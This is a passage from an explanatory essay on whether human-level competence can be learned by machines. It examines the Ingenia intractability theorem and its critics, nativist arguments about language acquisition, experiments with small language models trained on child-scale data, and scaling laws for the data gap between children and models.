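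If a perfect program exists, M will sometimes return a program that beats chance, and running M many times makes it very unlikely that every run fails. For instance, if M succeeds in one run out of 100, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1 percent. If no perfect program exists, M cannot return a program that beats chance, because no program of the allowed size does. Running M repeatedly and testing the programs it returns would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. No fast method can do that, so M can't exist.

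This argument depends on the size limit. In the second case, a program larger than k might still predict y well, so a method that could return larger programs could not be used to distinguish the two cases. Developers of neural networks often use many more parameters than a task requires, and nobody has proved that learning is NP-hard without a tight size limit. But if modern ciphers are secure, some functions that are quick to compute cannot be learned quickly from examples, even with no limit on program size.

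### Are today's systems "decoys"?

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing AI systems cannot have solved an intractable problem, because developers produce them in a limited time and so must have used a tractable method or cut a longer one short. They call these systems "decoys", which look human in casual tests but go wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to separate abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also rule out building a system piece by piece, because if engineers could build the parts quickly and combine them quickly, they could build the whole quickly.

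They expect the objection that AI systems seem to do much better than this. They reply that the tests are too easy, and that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Testing is often poor, but this reply relies on the theorem applying to the systems under test. If it doesn't, a good result may reflect real competence.

Even if the theorem does apply, NP-hardness describes how the computation needed for the worst cases grows with the size of the problem, not the size at which a problem becomes infeasible. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, yet by 2006 mathematicians had found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points. To show that human-level situations are out of reach, van Rooij and colleagues would need to estimate the computation required at that size, which the theorem does not let them do.

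### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy finds a more basic problem in the step that connects the two theorems. D is the distribution of human behaviour when the paper introduces AI-by-Learning, but it becomes any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time when M has to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. M might learn well from human behaviour and still fail on the strange distributions in Perfect-vs-Chance. In that case there is no contradiction, and the proof gives no reason to think M cannot exist.

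One possible reply is that AI-by-Learning was always meant to cover every such distribution. Guerzhoy notes that the paper's appendix requires a method that works "regardless of the distribution". He says the proof can then go through, but the problem no longer has anything to do with people. The proof then shows that some functions are quick to compute but cannot be learned efficiently from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

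He illustrates this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof works just as well if "human-like AI" is replaced with "a program that classifies ImageNet photographs", because nothing in it depends on what the situations and behaviours are. Yet a neural network learned to classify ImageNet in 2012. One could object that the photographs have a fixed size while the theorem is about growth, so he also gives the simpler example of a program that learns whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. This is easy to learn for images of any size, but the same proof would imply that it is intractable.

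If the theorem covered every kind of human behaviour, it would cover choosing the next word in a text. Language models meet its low bar on this task. They choose a word that a person might have written far more often than a random pick from the dictionary would, and they do it with thousands of words of context.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, since they gave Ingenia perfect data and a low standard to meet, which are much better conditions than real engineers have. But they also made the task harder by requiring a method that can handle any distribution. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, make legal moves, and most of what people write is grammatical. A learner whose inductive bias suits that structure may succeed where a general method fails.

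Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. The paper and its first author stress that D is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this requirement excludes far too little, because a computer can also efficiently produce strings that no person would ever write. A repair needs a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least a proof that some important part of it is as hard to learn as the worst cases.

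One candidate for that part is people's ability to follow any step-by-step procedure. A person with pen and paper could compute a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work out the rule from the results alone. But a learner that also saw the intermediate steps or the published instructions would have a much easier task. If the person used a secret key that was missing from the data, nobody could learn to predict the output, but we would learn nothing interesting about intelligence from that.

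Van Rooij presented the theorem at a workshop, and an account of the workshop in the Dutch online journal Neerlandistiek (2024) gives a more careful version of the claim, that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". An inductive bias is such an assumption, though the main gap in the proof concerns the distribution of the data rather than the class of models.

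Guerzhoy accepts that nobody has proved human behaviour to be tractable to learn, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable. He also allows that people may never find an inductive bias that works for it. He argues only that nobody has shown that finding one is mathematically impossible. The Ingenia Theorem was an attempt to show that learning human-like behaviour is infeasible, in the sense distinguished earlier from impossible, and whether it is infeasible remains an open question.

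### Would the theorem stop a child from learning?

Children learn to behave like the people around them from much worse data than Ingenia has. They hear unfinished sentences, see only some of what is going on, and often have to guess why an adult did something. Ingenia may use any method, including whatever a child's brain does. Van Rooij and colleagues count learning among the human cognitive capacities, and they allow that all human cognition may be tractable. If it is, there is already a tractable way to acquire human competence from experience, and a theorem that ruled out every such method would also rule out the one children use.

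They could answer that evolution gives children a head start. This is their best reply, but in making it they concede that learning can be tractable for a learner with the right inborn biases. Finding those biases, or some substitute for them, may be very hard, but it is a different problem from the one in the theorem.

They could also point out that a child can ask questions, try things and get corrections, while Ingenia only draws samples. This matters because computer scientists know of rules that a learner can find quickly by asking questions but probably not from random examples. But engineers can also build systems that ask questions and try things out, so on this reading the theorem would apply only to passive learners.

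Whatever a child does is human behaviour by definition, so a child's personal quirks don't have to match anyone else's. But the child does have to match other people on the meaning of "Tuesday" and the method of long division, which were settled before the child was born.

### The 2026 restatement

The claim appeared again in 2026 in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. Van Rooij and Guest say there that the earlier paper has shown human-level AI through machine learning to be intractable, and that the sun will die before anyone creates it. The theorem contains no figure that could be compared with the roughly five billion years astronomers give the sun.

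Some of the wording did become more cautious. The preprint says that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way, while the printed article changes this to "cannot realistically approximate" and limits the claim to reliability across all domains. A footnote in the preprint does say, however, that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks".

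This does not deal with the ImageNet example. Sorting photographs is a narrow task, but the proof has no premise about how broad a task is, so it cannot explain why narrow tasks are learnable and broad ones are not. The preprint does not cite Guerzhoy or offer a mathematical description of human behaviour to fill the gap he identified.

Van Rooij and Guest also argue, independently of the theorem, that no one has a tractable account of general abilities such as reasoning, planning or communication. This is a fair criticism of existing theories of the mind. But people do reason and plan, so if cognition is computation, as Van Rooij and Guest assume, a brain's resources must be enough for these abilities. Our lack of a theory does not rule out finding a working system by search, since evolution produced one without a theory.

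They also warn against treating a successful AI model as an explanation of the mind. People used tables to predict the tides long before they knew that the moon's gravity caused them, and a system that predicts human behaviour might explain just as little. This matters a great deal to psychologists but less to the question of competence, since a ship's captain can use an accurate table to enter the harbour at high water without knowing what causes the tides.

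### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, who doubt that mathematics can simulate the mind, also question whether the other condition for successful learning holds, namely that new cases come from the same source as the examples. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human minds and societies are complex systems, whose parts keep changing and affect each other in ways that depend on context. Such systems are also non-ergodic, which roughly means that watching one for a long time does not show how often each possible state will occur. Dealing cards from a well-shuffled pack is ergodic, because an observer who sees enough hands learns how common a pair of aces is. Watching history does not give the same kind of knowledge, because the next century may contain situations that no earlier century did.

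They conclude that human behaviour has no fixed distribution from which to draw a representative sample. A learned model captures the regularities in its training data, but the system that produced the data has since changed. Conversation is one of their main examples. What a person says next depends on their history, their intentions and everything said so far, so no collection of past conversations is a representative sample of future ones.

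They are right that the usual mathematical guarantees fail. The calculation with 70,000 examples doesn't apply if the new strings come from a different source. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that learning will fail. Someone who learned to add up prices as a child in 1990 can still do it today, although the prices have changed and some of the products are new, because the rules of addition are the same. A learner needs some regularities to last, though not the whole distribution, and it needs a bias that leads it to pick those regularities up. If no regularities lasted, the No Free Lunch theorem would apply, and people couldn't learn either.

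Some learned models of complex systems also work well. The atmosphere is chaotic, receives a constant supply of energy from the sun, and never exactly repeats itself. Yet Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on about four decades of weather records, and in 2023 the company's researchers reported that it beat the leading conventional system on most measures for forecasts up to ten days ahead. Conversation has also proved more learnable than the book suggests, since judges often mistook GPT-4.5 for a human.

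Landgrebe and Smith could reply that ten days is not long and that fooling a judge in a short chat is easy. But as with the simulated brain, a machine can match human competence without predicting what a particular person will say next year.

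## How much of human competence is itself learned?

The reply that people depend on training too assumes that people learn most of what they can do. Nativists dispute this. They hold that children are born with knowledge, or at least strong biases, about particular subjects such as language. Empiricists think children get most of their competence from experience, using learning abilities that work for any subject. If the nativists are right, children start with something that a language model lacks.

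Neither side believes in a completely blank slate. The No Free Lunch theorem implies that a learner without any biases could not generalise, so the two sides disagree about how much is inborn and how specific it is.

### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known nativist argument comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, and its standard example is how English speakers form yes/no questions. "The man will leave" becomes "Will the man leave?" A child who hears many such sentences could settle on either of two rules:

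- **Word-order rule:** move the first auxiliary verb (a helper such as "will", "is" or "can") to the front.
- **Main-clause rule:** move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.

Both rules give the same question for short sentences, but they give different questions for "The man who is reading will leave." The word-order rule produces "Is the man who reading will leave?", and the main-clause rule produces "Will the man who is reading leave?"

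Children rarely hear sentences that would tell them which rule for forming questions is right. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, cite an estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1 percent of what adults say to children, though their own count was 0.22 percent. In a 1987 study by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, three- to five-year-olds who put questions to a Jabba the Hutt doll still avoided the mistake that the word-order rule predicts. The younger children made other mistakes, but those over about four and a half consistently used the main-clause rule.

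Yang and colleagues set out the argument from the poverty of the stimulus roughly like this:

1. A child has to pick the right rule from many possible ones.
2. The speech that children hear is too sparse and noisy to rule out most of the wrong ones.
3. Children reliably arrive at the right rule anyway.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learner could do this.
5. Children must therefore have inborn biases that are specific to language.

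Empiricists usually dispute step 2. At a tenth of one percent, a child who has heard two million sentences might have heard up to 2,000 of the useful kind. The child may also have indirect evidence. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) explains that a child could notice that other parts of English depend on how words group into phrases and guess that questions do too.

The move from step 4 to step 5 is also weak. A general learner might be able to manage it even if nobody can see how. And even if children need an inborn preference for rules about groups over rules about order, the preference might not be specific to language, since people also organise plans and visual scenes into parts within parts.

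### What infants seem to know

Nativists also point to experiments on babies who are too young to have been taught anything. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others argue that infants have core knowledge, a small set of inborn systems for dealing with objects, agents, number and space. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge. They then put a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped on reaching it, as if they expected the hidden box to still be there and to be solid. Critics reply that infants may simply like to watch the longer movement. Five months is also long enough to learn a lot about objects.

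Learning is less likely to explain what newborns do. Véronique Izard and colleagues reported in 2009 that babies a few days old who heard strings of 4 or 12 syllables looked longer at pictures with a matching number of shapes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador cites evidence in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them.

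These inborn abilities are real but modest. A baby who can tell 4 from 12 still has to learn arithmetic, and a baby who is interested in faces still has to learn which one is its grandmother's. Zador describes the inborn part as scaffolding. When rat pups first explore an open space outside the nest, cells in their brains already form a map of it, but which places go on the map depends on where the pups are.

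The AI researcher Walid Saba makes a much stronger claim in a post for Communications of the ACM. He argues that some knowledge cannot come from data, such as the knowledge that if a ball is in a bag and the bag is in a room, the ball is in the room. He says that everyone knows such truths equally and with certainty, and that learning anything with zero error would take infinitely many examples. He concludes that these truths must be in our DNA.

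But evolution has also had only a finite number of examples. If no finite amount of experience could supply the rule, natural selection could not have put it in the genome either. Saba is right that finite data cannot guarantee zero error, but a learner that prefers simple rules may still find exactly the right one after a few cases. People can also be told a rule. Saba thinks this is how they learn that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius, and a language model can be told the same thing in text.

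### How much can a genome hold?

The size of the human genome limits how much competence can be inborn. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, which gives a total of about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

According to Zador, the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or at least a hundred trillion connections in total. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 460 terabytes. This is some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the whole genome encoded only the brain.

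The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neurons connect to which needs only 302², or about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million. Evolution could have specified the worm's wiring connection by connection, but in our case it could only supply rules for growing a brain, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

The genome's limited size doesn't show that people must learn nearly everything, because a short rule can produce a very large structure. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, is enough to wire a grid of any size. Some animals also inherit elaborate behaviour through genomes no larger than ours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents. Zador thinks most animal behaviour is inherited in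 this way, though he calls humans an outlier because we spend so long learning.

Whether compact rules can carry a ready-made skill is something that researchers can test on artificial networks. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a paper on which Zador was an author, used two networks. The large one, which stands for the brain, classifies images of handwritten digits and has 636,010 parameters. The small one stands for the genome and never sees a digit. Every neuron in the large network has a ten-bit label, and the small network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair fills in the large network. (Separate small networks handle each layer.)

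The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Train the large network briefly on 10,000 images.
2. Train the small networks to reproduce the large network's parameters as closely as they can.
3. Replace the large network's parameters with these approximations and begin again.

After 500 rounds, small networks with 1,973 parameters in total generated a large network that read 94 percent of new digits correctly before it had any training of its own. Ordinary training reaches about 98 percent. With only 613 parameters, the small networks still generated one that read 79 percent correctly. When the researchers shuffled the generated parameters, accuracy fell to chance, 10 percent, so the skill depended on the pattern of connections and not just on their typical strength.

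Compression helped learning less than the researchers had hoped. On colour photographs of cats, airplanes and the like, a generated network started at 76 percent accuracy but then improved no faster than an ordinary network at the same level. A network that started with the compressed skill at recognising digits learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. The results were better in the move from photographs to house numbers, where the compressed version was as useful a starting point as the full set of parameters, despite being about 92 times smaller.

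So a small set of rules can encode a working skill, at least for simple tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not model how evolution finds such rules, because it copies what the large network has learned back into the small ones, and animals cannot write what they learn into their genes. The experiment also compressed the digit network only 322-fold and a network that played a video game about 3,500-fold, both far less than 600,000-fold.

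### What people cannot do without teaching

Children need exposure to language to acquire it, however much the genome supplies. The most famous case is Genie, a girl in California whose father kept her in isolation until she was 13. She learned many words afterwards but never mastered grammar. Her case is hard to interpret, though, because her father had also abused and neglected her in other ways.

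Deaf children in loving families that do not sign are better evidence. Some of them have almost no usable language until they start school. In 2002, Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi reported on deaf adults who had all started learning American Sign Language (ASL) at school. Those who had learned a spoken language as small children, before they lost their hearing, did much better on ASL grammar than those who had no early language. Both groups started signing late, so a late start alone does not explain the difference.

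Missing out on language can affect other abilities too. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with gestures of their own. These adults had jobs and handled money, but they could not reliably match a group of more than three objects with an equal number of others. If infants have an inborn sense of number, it does not seem to develop into exact counting by itself.

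Other evidence, from Nicaragua, favours the nativists. When the country opened new schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the pupils had no common sign language, and they created one. Younger pupils then learned it from them and made its grammar more regular. Children evidently add structure that their input lacks, although we cannot tell from this case whether the tendency is specific to language.

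Reading is hard to explain as an innate ability. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, notes that the earliest scripts are only about five thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have shaped a part of the brain for them. Learning to read takes over a patch of visual cortex that evolved for something else. It also changes how people hear speech. In a 1979 study by José Morais and colleagues, illiterate adults in Portugal failed at adding or removing a single speech sound, the equivalent of saying "farm" without the f. Similar adults who had learned to read late in life could do it. A later study in China found the same difficulty in adults who read only Chinese characters, so the skill depends on learning an alphabet. Most literate people find it obvious that "farm" begins with a separate sound, but they notice it because someone taught them to read.

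Algebra and computer programming are even more recent. Much of the competence people have in mind when they ask whether AI can match humans therefore depends heavily on teaching. A nativist can accept this and reply that the teaching works only because of capacities children are born with, which is why so much of the debate returns to language.

### Grammar from a child's share of words

Linguists can use language models to test step 4 of Chomsky's argument. The networks have inductive biases, but nobody has built grammar into the standard designs. If one of them learned English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, that would show that a learner doesn't need language-specific biases, even if children have them. Commercial models cannot settle this because they train on far more text. Since 2023, researchers have therefore competed in the BabyLM challenge to train the best model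 they can on 10 million or 100 million words.

The usual test uses pairs of sentences such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model scores a point if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) collected results on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 such pairs. Individual people score close to 90 percent on it.

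| Type of model | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 80% | 85% |
| MiniBERTa | 73% | 80% |
| GPT-2 | 66% | 75% |

The two BERT designs learn by filling in missing words, using the words on both sides of each gap. GPT-2 predicts each word only from the ones before it, which is closer to a listener's situation, and it does worst. Most of the models also go through their training text several times, which no child can do with speech.

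BLiMP mostly covers ordinary grammar, whereas PoSH-Bench, a test built by Yang and colleagues, focuses on four constructions that nativists regard as hard to learn from what children hear, including yes/no questions. GPT-2 models trained on a mixture of transcribed speech and simple writing scored 65 percent with 10 million words and 69 percent with 50 million. On yes/no questions, they did hardly better than chance at any size. For *How poor is the stimulus?*, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues had earlier trained networks on nearly 10 million words of real conversation with children, and those networks did not learn the main-clause rule either.

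Yang and colleagues take the above-chance scores as evidence against the claim that these constructions can be learned only with inborn syntax. They also built in three biases, two linguistic and one more general, which improved grammar overall but did not consistently help with the four hard cases. Bazin and colleagues conclude from the same scores that the models have not refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, but add that the models' failures do not prove an inborn grammar necessary. Their reading is safer for question formation, where the models had very little success.

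Grammar is also only part of knowing a language. In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) tested 45 models on "the" and "a", which English-speaking children use well by the age of two or three. The models had to choose the article wherever a child had used one in recorded conversations between 12 children and their mothers. Thirty models passed a test of whether they combined both articles freely with different nouns.

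The other test measured how often speakers switch between "a" and "the" when they repeat a noun the other person has just used. If a mother asks "Have you ever had an itch?", the child may reply "That's the itch over there", where "an itch" would sound odd. Adults talking to each other switch about 22 percent of the time, and the children switched about as often. Two typical models trained on 10 million words switched about 43 percent of the time, as though their choice of article depended little on what the other person had just said.

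Only two models, trained on 100 million and 30 billion words, passed both tests. Passing meant only that there was no statistically significant gap across 12 children, so the pass mark exaggerates the differences among the larger models. One version of GPT-2, for example, failed while switching 25 percent of the time. But the gap between 43 and 22 percent is large and suggests that models of this size do not learn from 10 million words what a small child does.

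### Impossible languages and the linguists' dispute

Some linguists think these experiments are irrelevant because a language model is the wrong kind of thing to learn a language. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer a large set of commentaries on their earlier article, which argued that models can teach linguists something without replacing linguistic theory. They believe many of their critics wrongly infer that because language has a hierarchical structure and models train on strings of words, models can only learn which words tend to follow which.

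The inference goes back to Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It is grammatical but very improbable, and the statistical models of the 1950s, which looked only at the last few words, could not separate grammaticality from probability. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people learn language from sound and still end up representing more than sound. Their example is question formation. In 2018 researchers found that networks trained to turn statements into questions learned the word-order rule. In 2025 another group used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and the networks learned the main-clause rule. This shows that a suitable bias can come from how a network trains, without anyone building in grammar. Whether children's actual input would be enough remains open because, as Yang and colleagues point out, most of the positive results on questions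 come from artificial data.

Several commentators raised the problem of impossible languages. No known human language has a rule such as "put the negative after the third word", and nativists explain this by saying that the human language faculty cannot acquire rules that count words. If a model learned such a language as easily as English, it would be a poor guide to human learning. Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested this in 2024 by training models on scrambled and otherwise unnatural versions of English. Two of the commentators, Bowers and Mitchell, say that only two of the versions were harder for the models to learn than English, while Futrell and Mahowald say that all of them were.

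They add that people may not pass this test either. In a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned made-up, impossible rules for Italian about as accurately and as quickly as real ones. Nativists can reply that activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain important for language, increased with learning only for the real rules, so people may have solved the impossible ones as puzzles. If so, a system can have biases that suit human language and still learn other things, which is close to what Futrell and Mahowald claim about models.

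Their conclusion is narrower than their critics suggest. Bazin and colleagues list them among the researchers who say that language models refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, but in the 2026 response they say that models do not count against inborn biases as such. They reject the idea that the biases must be specific to language and must rule out some grammars absolutely. In neural networks, the biases that matter are mostly soft preferences, which enough evidence can override. The commentators Rawski and Heinz object that every learner has some hard limits, since none can consider an uncomputable rule. That is true, but such a weak limit cannot explain why children choose the main-clause rule.

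Large language models are relevant to this question even though no child learns as they do. Zador wrote in 2019 that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, and he expected that only a machine structured like the brain could match human abilities. Language models now hold long, fluent conversations with no inborn grammar and little resemblance to a brain, but their training required far more words than any child hears.

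## Why do machines need more data than children, and can they get it?

Children learn to talk from tens of millions of words, while developers now train large language models on tens of trillions. Everyone agrees that this gap is large, but people disagree about what causes it and whether it makes human-like competence impractical for machines to learn.

### How big is the gap?

Adults say about 561,000 words a month to an average child, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). That comes to about 20 million by the third birthday, and Frank gives 30 to 40 million as a rough upper limit. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) estimates between 100 million and 1 billion words for a 13-year-old, extrapolating from a study of much younger children.

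Alibaba trained Qwen 3, a family of open models released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. A token of English averages about three-quarters of a word, so this is roughly 27 trillion words.

| Age of child | Words heard | Words in Qwen 3's training data for each word the child heard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 to 40 million | about 700,000 to 1.4 million |
| 13 | 100 million to 1 billion | 27,000 to 270,000 |

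In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that leading models train on close to a million times as much data as a person takes in by adulthood. He estimates about 200 million tokens for the person and tens to hundreds of trillions for the models, which would put the ratio anywhere from 50,000 to a million or more.

These ratios compare learners who end up knowing different things. Qwen 3 can discuss tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old can do. A fairer test is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and see what it learns. On the BLiMP grammar test, small models trained on 100 million words scored fairly close to people, so the gap for ordinary grammar is much smaller than the word counts suggest.

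Yang and colleagues still found a gap in binding, the rules for which noun a word such as "herself" refers to. In "Anna's mother washed herself", for example, it has to be the mother. Models did better than chance after 10 million words, as four-year-olds do, but levelled off at about 75 percent even with 100 million. Children reach 90 percent by the age of six, when they have heard about 40 million words at Frank's average rate.

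Models do even worse when trained on the speech that individual children hear. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) used recordings from 20 English-speaking families whose children wore cameras at home between six months and three years of age. The researchers trained one model on each family's transcripts and another on all the transcripts combined, about 2.8 million tokens. On a grammar test where guessing scores 50 percent, the GPT-2 models trained on single families averaged 55 percent, and the one trained on all the families scored 67 percent. On tests of everyday knowledge, and of whether a model can infer that a kind of animal shares the properties of its larger group, every version scored within about a percentage point of chance. The recordings cover only part of what each child heard, and the transcripts leave out what the child saw.

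The source of the words matters as well as their number. A follow-up study, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026), trained models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. Each model predicted speech from its own home better than speech from the others. About 95 percent of that gap came from words missing from the model's training data, such as names and household terms, which made up only 6 percent of the test. A much simpler program that counts short sequences of words showed nearly the same pattern. Mixing speech from more children made the models better at predicting the speech around children in general, but did not clearly improve their grammar. At this scale, a model mostly learns the vocabulary of its source.

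### Children learn faster as they go

Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, thinks children may need less data partly because each new word they hear teaches them more than the last one did. He builds on the older accumulator model, which treats each word as a bucket. Each time the child hears the word, a drop falls into its bucket, and the child knows the word once the bucket is full. In the simplest version every drop is the same size, but in Frank's the drops can get bigger as the child gets older.

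In his model, the probability that a child says a given word is

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

where δ is the difficulty of the word and θ is the child's ability, which depends on age:

θ = ξ + κ log(t/18) + log H

Here t is the child's age in months, ξ is how efficiently this child learns, and H is the number of waking hours in a month. The important number is κ, the acceleration. The formulas imply that the odds of saying the word, P/(1 − P), grow in proportion to t^κ. If κ is 1, the odds grow in proportion to the child's total experience, as they would with drops of a constant size.

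Suppose a child has a 5 percent chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months. The chance at 24 months is 6.6 percent if κ is 1 and 62 percent if κ is 12.

Frank fitted the model to reports on 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, from three American English datasets, one Norwegian and one Japanese. On at least three occasions, parents had ticked off the words their child said. The average κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the datasets, and the model estimated κ to be above 1 for 99.5 percent of children. With κ fixed at 1, the model could not reproduce the pattern in the reports, because it predicted that children would not say some ordinary early words until about age 21.

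Frank then trained GPT-2 models on transcripts of conversations with children. The training sets ranged from half a million words to 24 million, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. For about 600 words from the parents' checklists, he measured how the model's loss on the word fell as the data grew. The steepness of that fall, which corresponds to κ, was about 1. The result was the same for models that went through the same text repeatedly and for separate models trained on larger and larger shares of it. When he applied this method to the children's data, their values were still far higher.

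The difference is large, but its cause is uncertain. Frank's model describes how vocabulary grows with age, but as toddlers get older they also process speech faster, their memory improves, and they gain control of their mouths. This last change matters because parents reported the words that children said rather than the ones they understood. Frank accepts that his evidence is statistical and that establishing the mechanism would require an experiment.

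The exponent κ also depends on when we start counting children's experience. Frank counts from birth, but if only the speech heard after ten months helped children, the rise from 5 to 62 percent would require a κ of about 6, still well above 1.

Another possible cause is that children learn how to learn. A child who knows "cup" and "plate" can guess that the unfamiliar word in "pass me the ladle" refers to the one thing on the table she can't name. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Large language models can do something similar through in-context learning, often using a new term correctly after one example. Frank points out that this ability usually emerges only after training on much more data than a child receives. His GPT-2 models were too small, and trained on too little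 data, to show whether learning in large models ever speeds up in the same way.

### What more data buys

The steady progress of Frank's models follows a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. As a function of the amount of data D, the loss is

L = E + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. B and β are constants that researchers estimate. B/D^β is the reducible loss, the part that more data can remove. Halving the reducible loss requires increasing D by a factor of 2^(1/β).

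Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated β at 0.28 in the 2022 Chinchilla paper. At that value, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as much data. Halving it twice takes about 140 times as much, and three times about 1,700. Frank's own models gave a β of 0.32, for which each halving takes about 9 times as much data. By his formula, the reducible loss is 1.36 with 24 million words, so reducing it to 0.68 would take about 210 million words, and reducing it to 0.34 would take about 1.8 billion.

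More data keeps helping, but each equal improvement requires far more data than the one before. The scaling law doesn't measure how useful a given fall in loss is, since a small improvement in prediction may reflect a useful new skill or just better guesses at punctuation. It also describes a particular way of training, and another method could have a different curve.

One way to learn from less data is to use a larger network. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, suggests that this is part of how the brain does it. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which is perhaps 15 times the number of parameters in one of the largest current models. The model's parameter count is a rumour, and nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth. Evolution could not lengthen childhood much, so it made the network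 huge relative to the data.

Patel replies that size cannot save nearly enough. The full scaling law has a second term for the number of parameters, N:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34. When developers divide a fixed amount of computing between model size and data to minimize loss, the parameter term is β/α (0.28/0.34, or about 0.82) times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large at the same loss. That would reduce the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10 and compares it with the gap between machines and people, which is a factor of thousands to millions. He concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

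Patel's calculation is sound for networks trained in the current way, but it assumes a fixed loss that people do not reach. According to the LessWrong essay, even language models from 2022 were better than people at predicting the next token. A machine may therefore not need such a low loss to match human competence, so the data needed to reach that loss is a poor guide to the data needed to match people. Patel also assumes that only the size of the network changes, but a better training method could shift the whole curve.

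### Does evolution count as training?

The LessWrong essay argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A new network starts with random parameters, whereas a child starts with whatever evolution has supplied. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours also has about 16 years of experience moving around and watching traffic. On this view, the 30 hours correspond to fine-tuning, and evolution and childhood to pretraining.

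The best evidence that prior knowledge helps people learn quickly is a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues asked people to play a simple video game. Most of the game's objects had familiar meanings, such as ladders to climb and spikes to avoid, and players finished in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects, players took more than 20 minutes, and many resorted to memorising moves. Removing the familiar meanings from a smaller version of the game hardly affected an AI agent that learned from scratch, because it had never relied on them. People had learned the original game quickly largely because they already knew what its objects meant.

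But this shows only that earlier knowledge is valuable, not whether it came from evolution or childhood. If people learned most of it in childhood, the data they learned it from counts toward their own total, which is still comparatively small. The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, and Patel infers that evolution contributed something more like good goals and learning rules than trained parameters. On this view, evolution supplied less knowledge, but good learning rules could still greatly reduce the data people need.

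Patel also argues that the gap remains after pretraining. He writes that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, whereas developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill they want a model to have. His evidence is mostly job advertisements from companies that sell such data. These show what developers are willing to buy, which may be much more than a model needs to become merely competent.

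Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, offered a way to separate the two explanations when he spoke to Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may well have prepared us for driving. It cannot have prepared us for mathematics or programming, which are far too recent. If people still learn these quickly and reliably, Sutskever reasons, they must have a better way of learning in general. (He included language at first, but then put the weight on the other two.)

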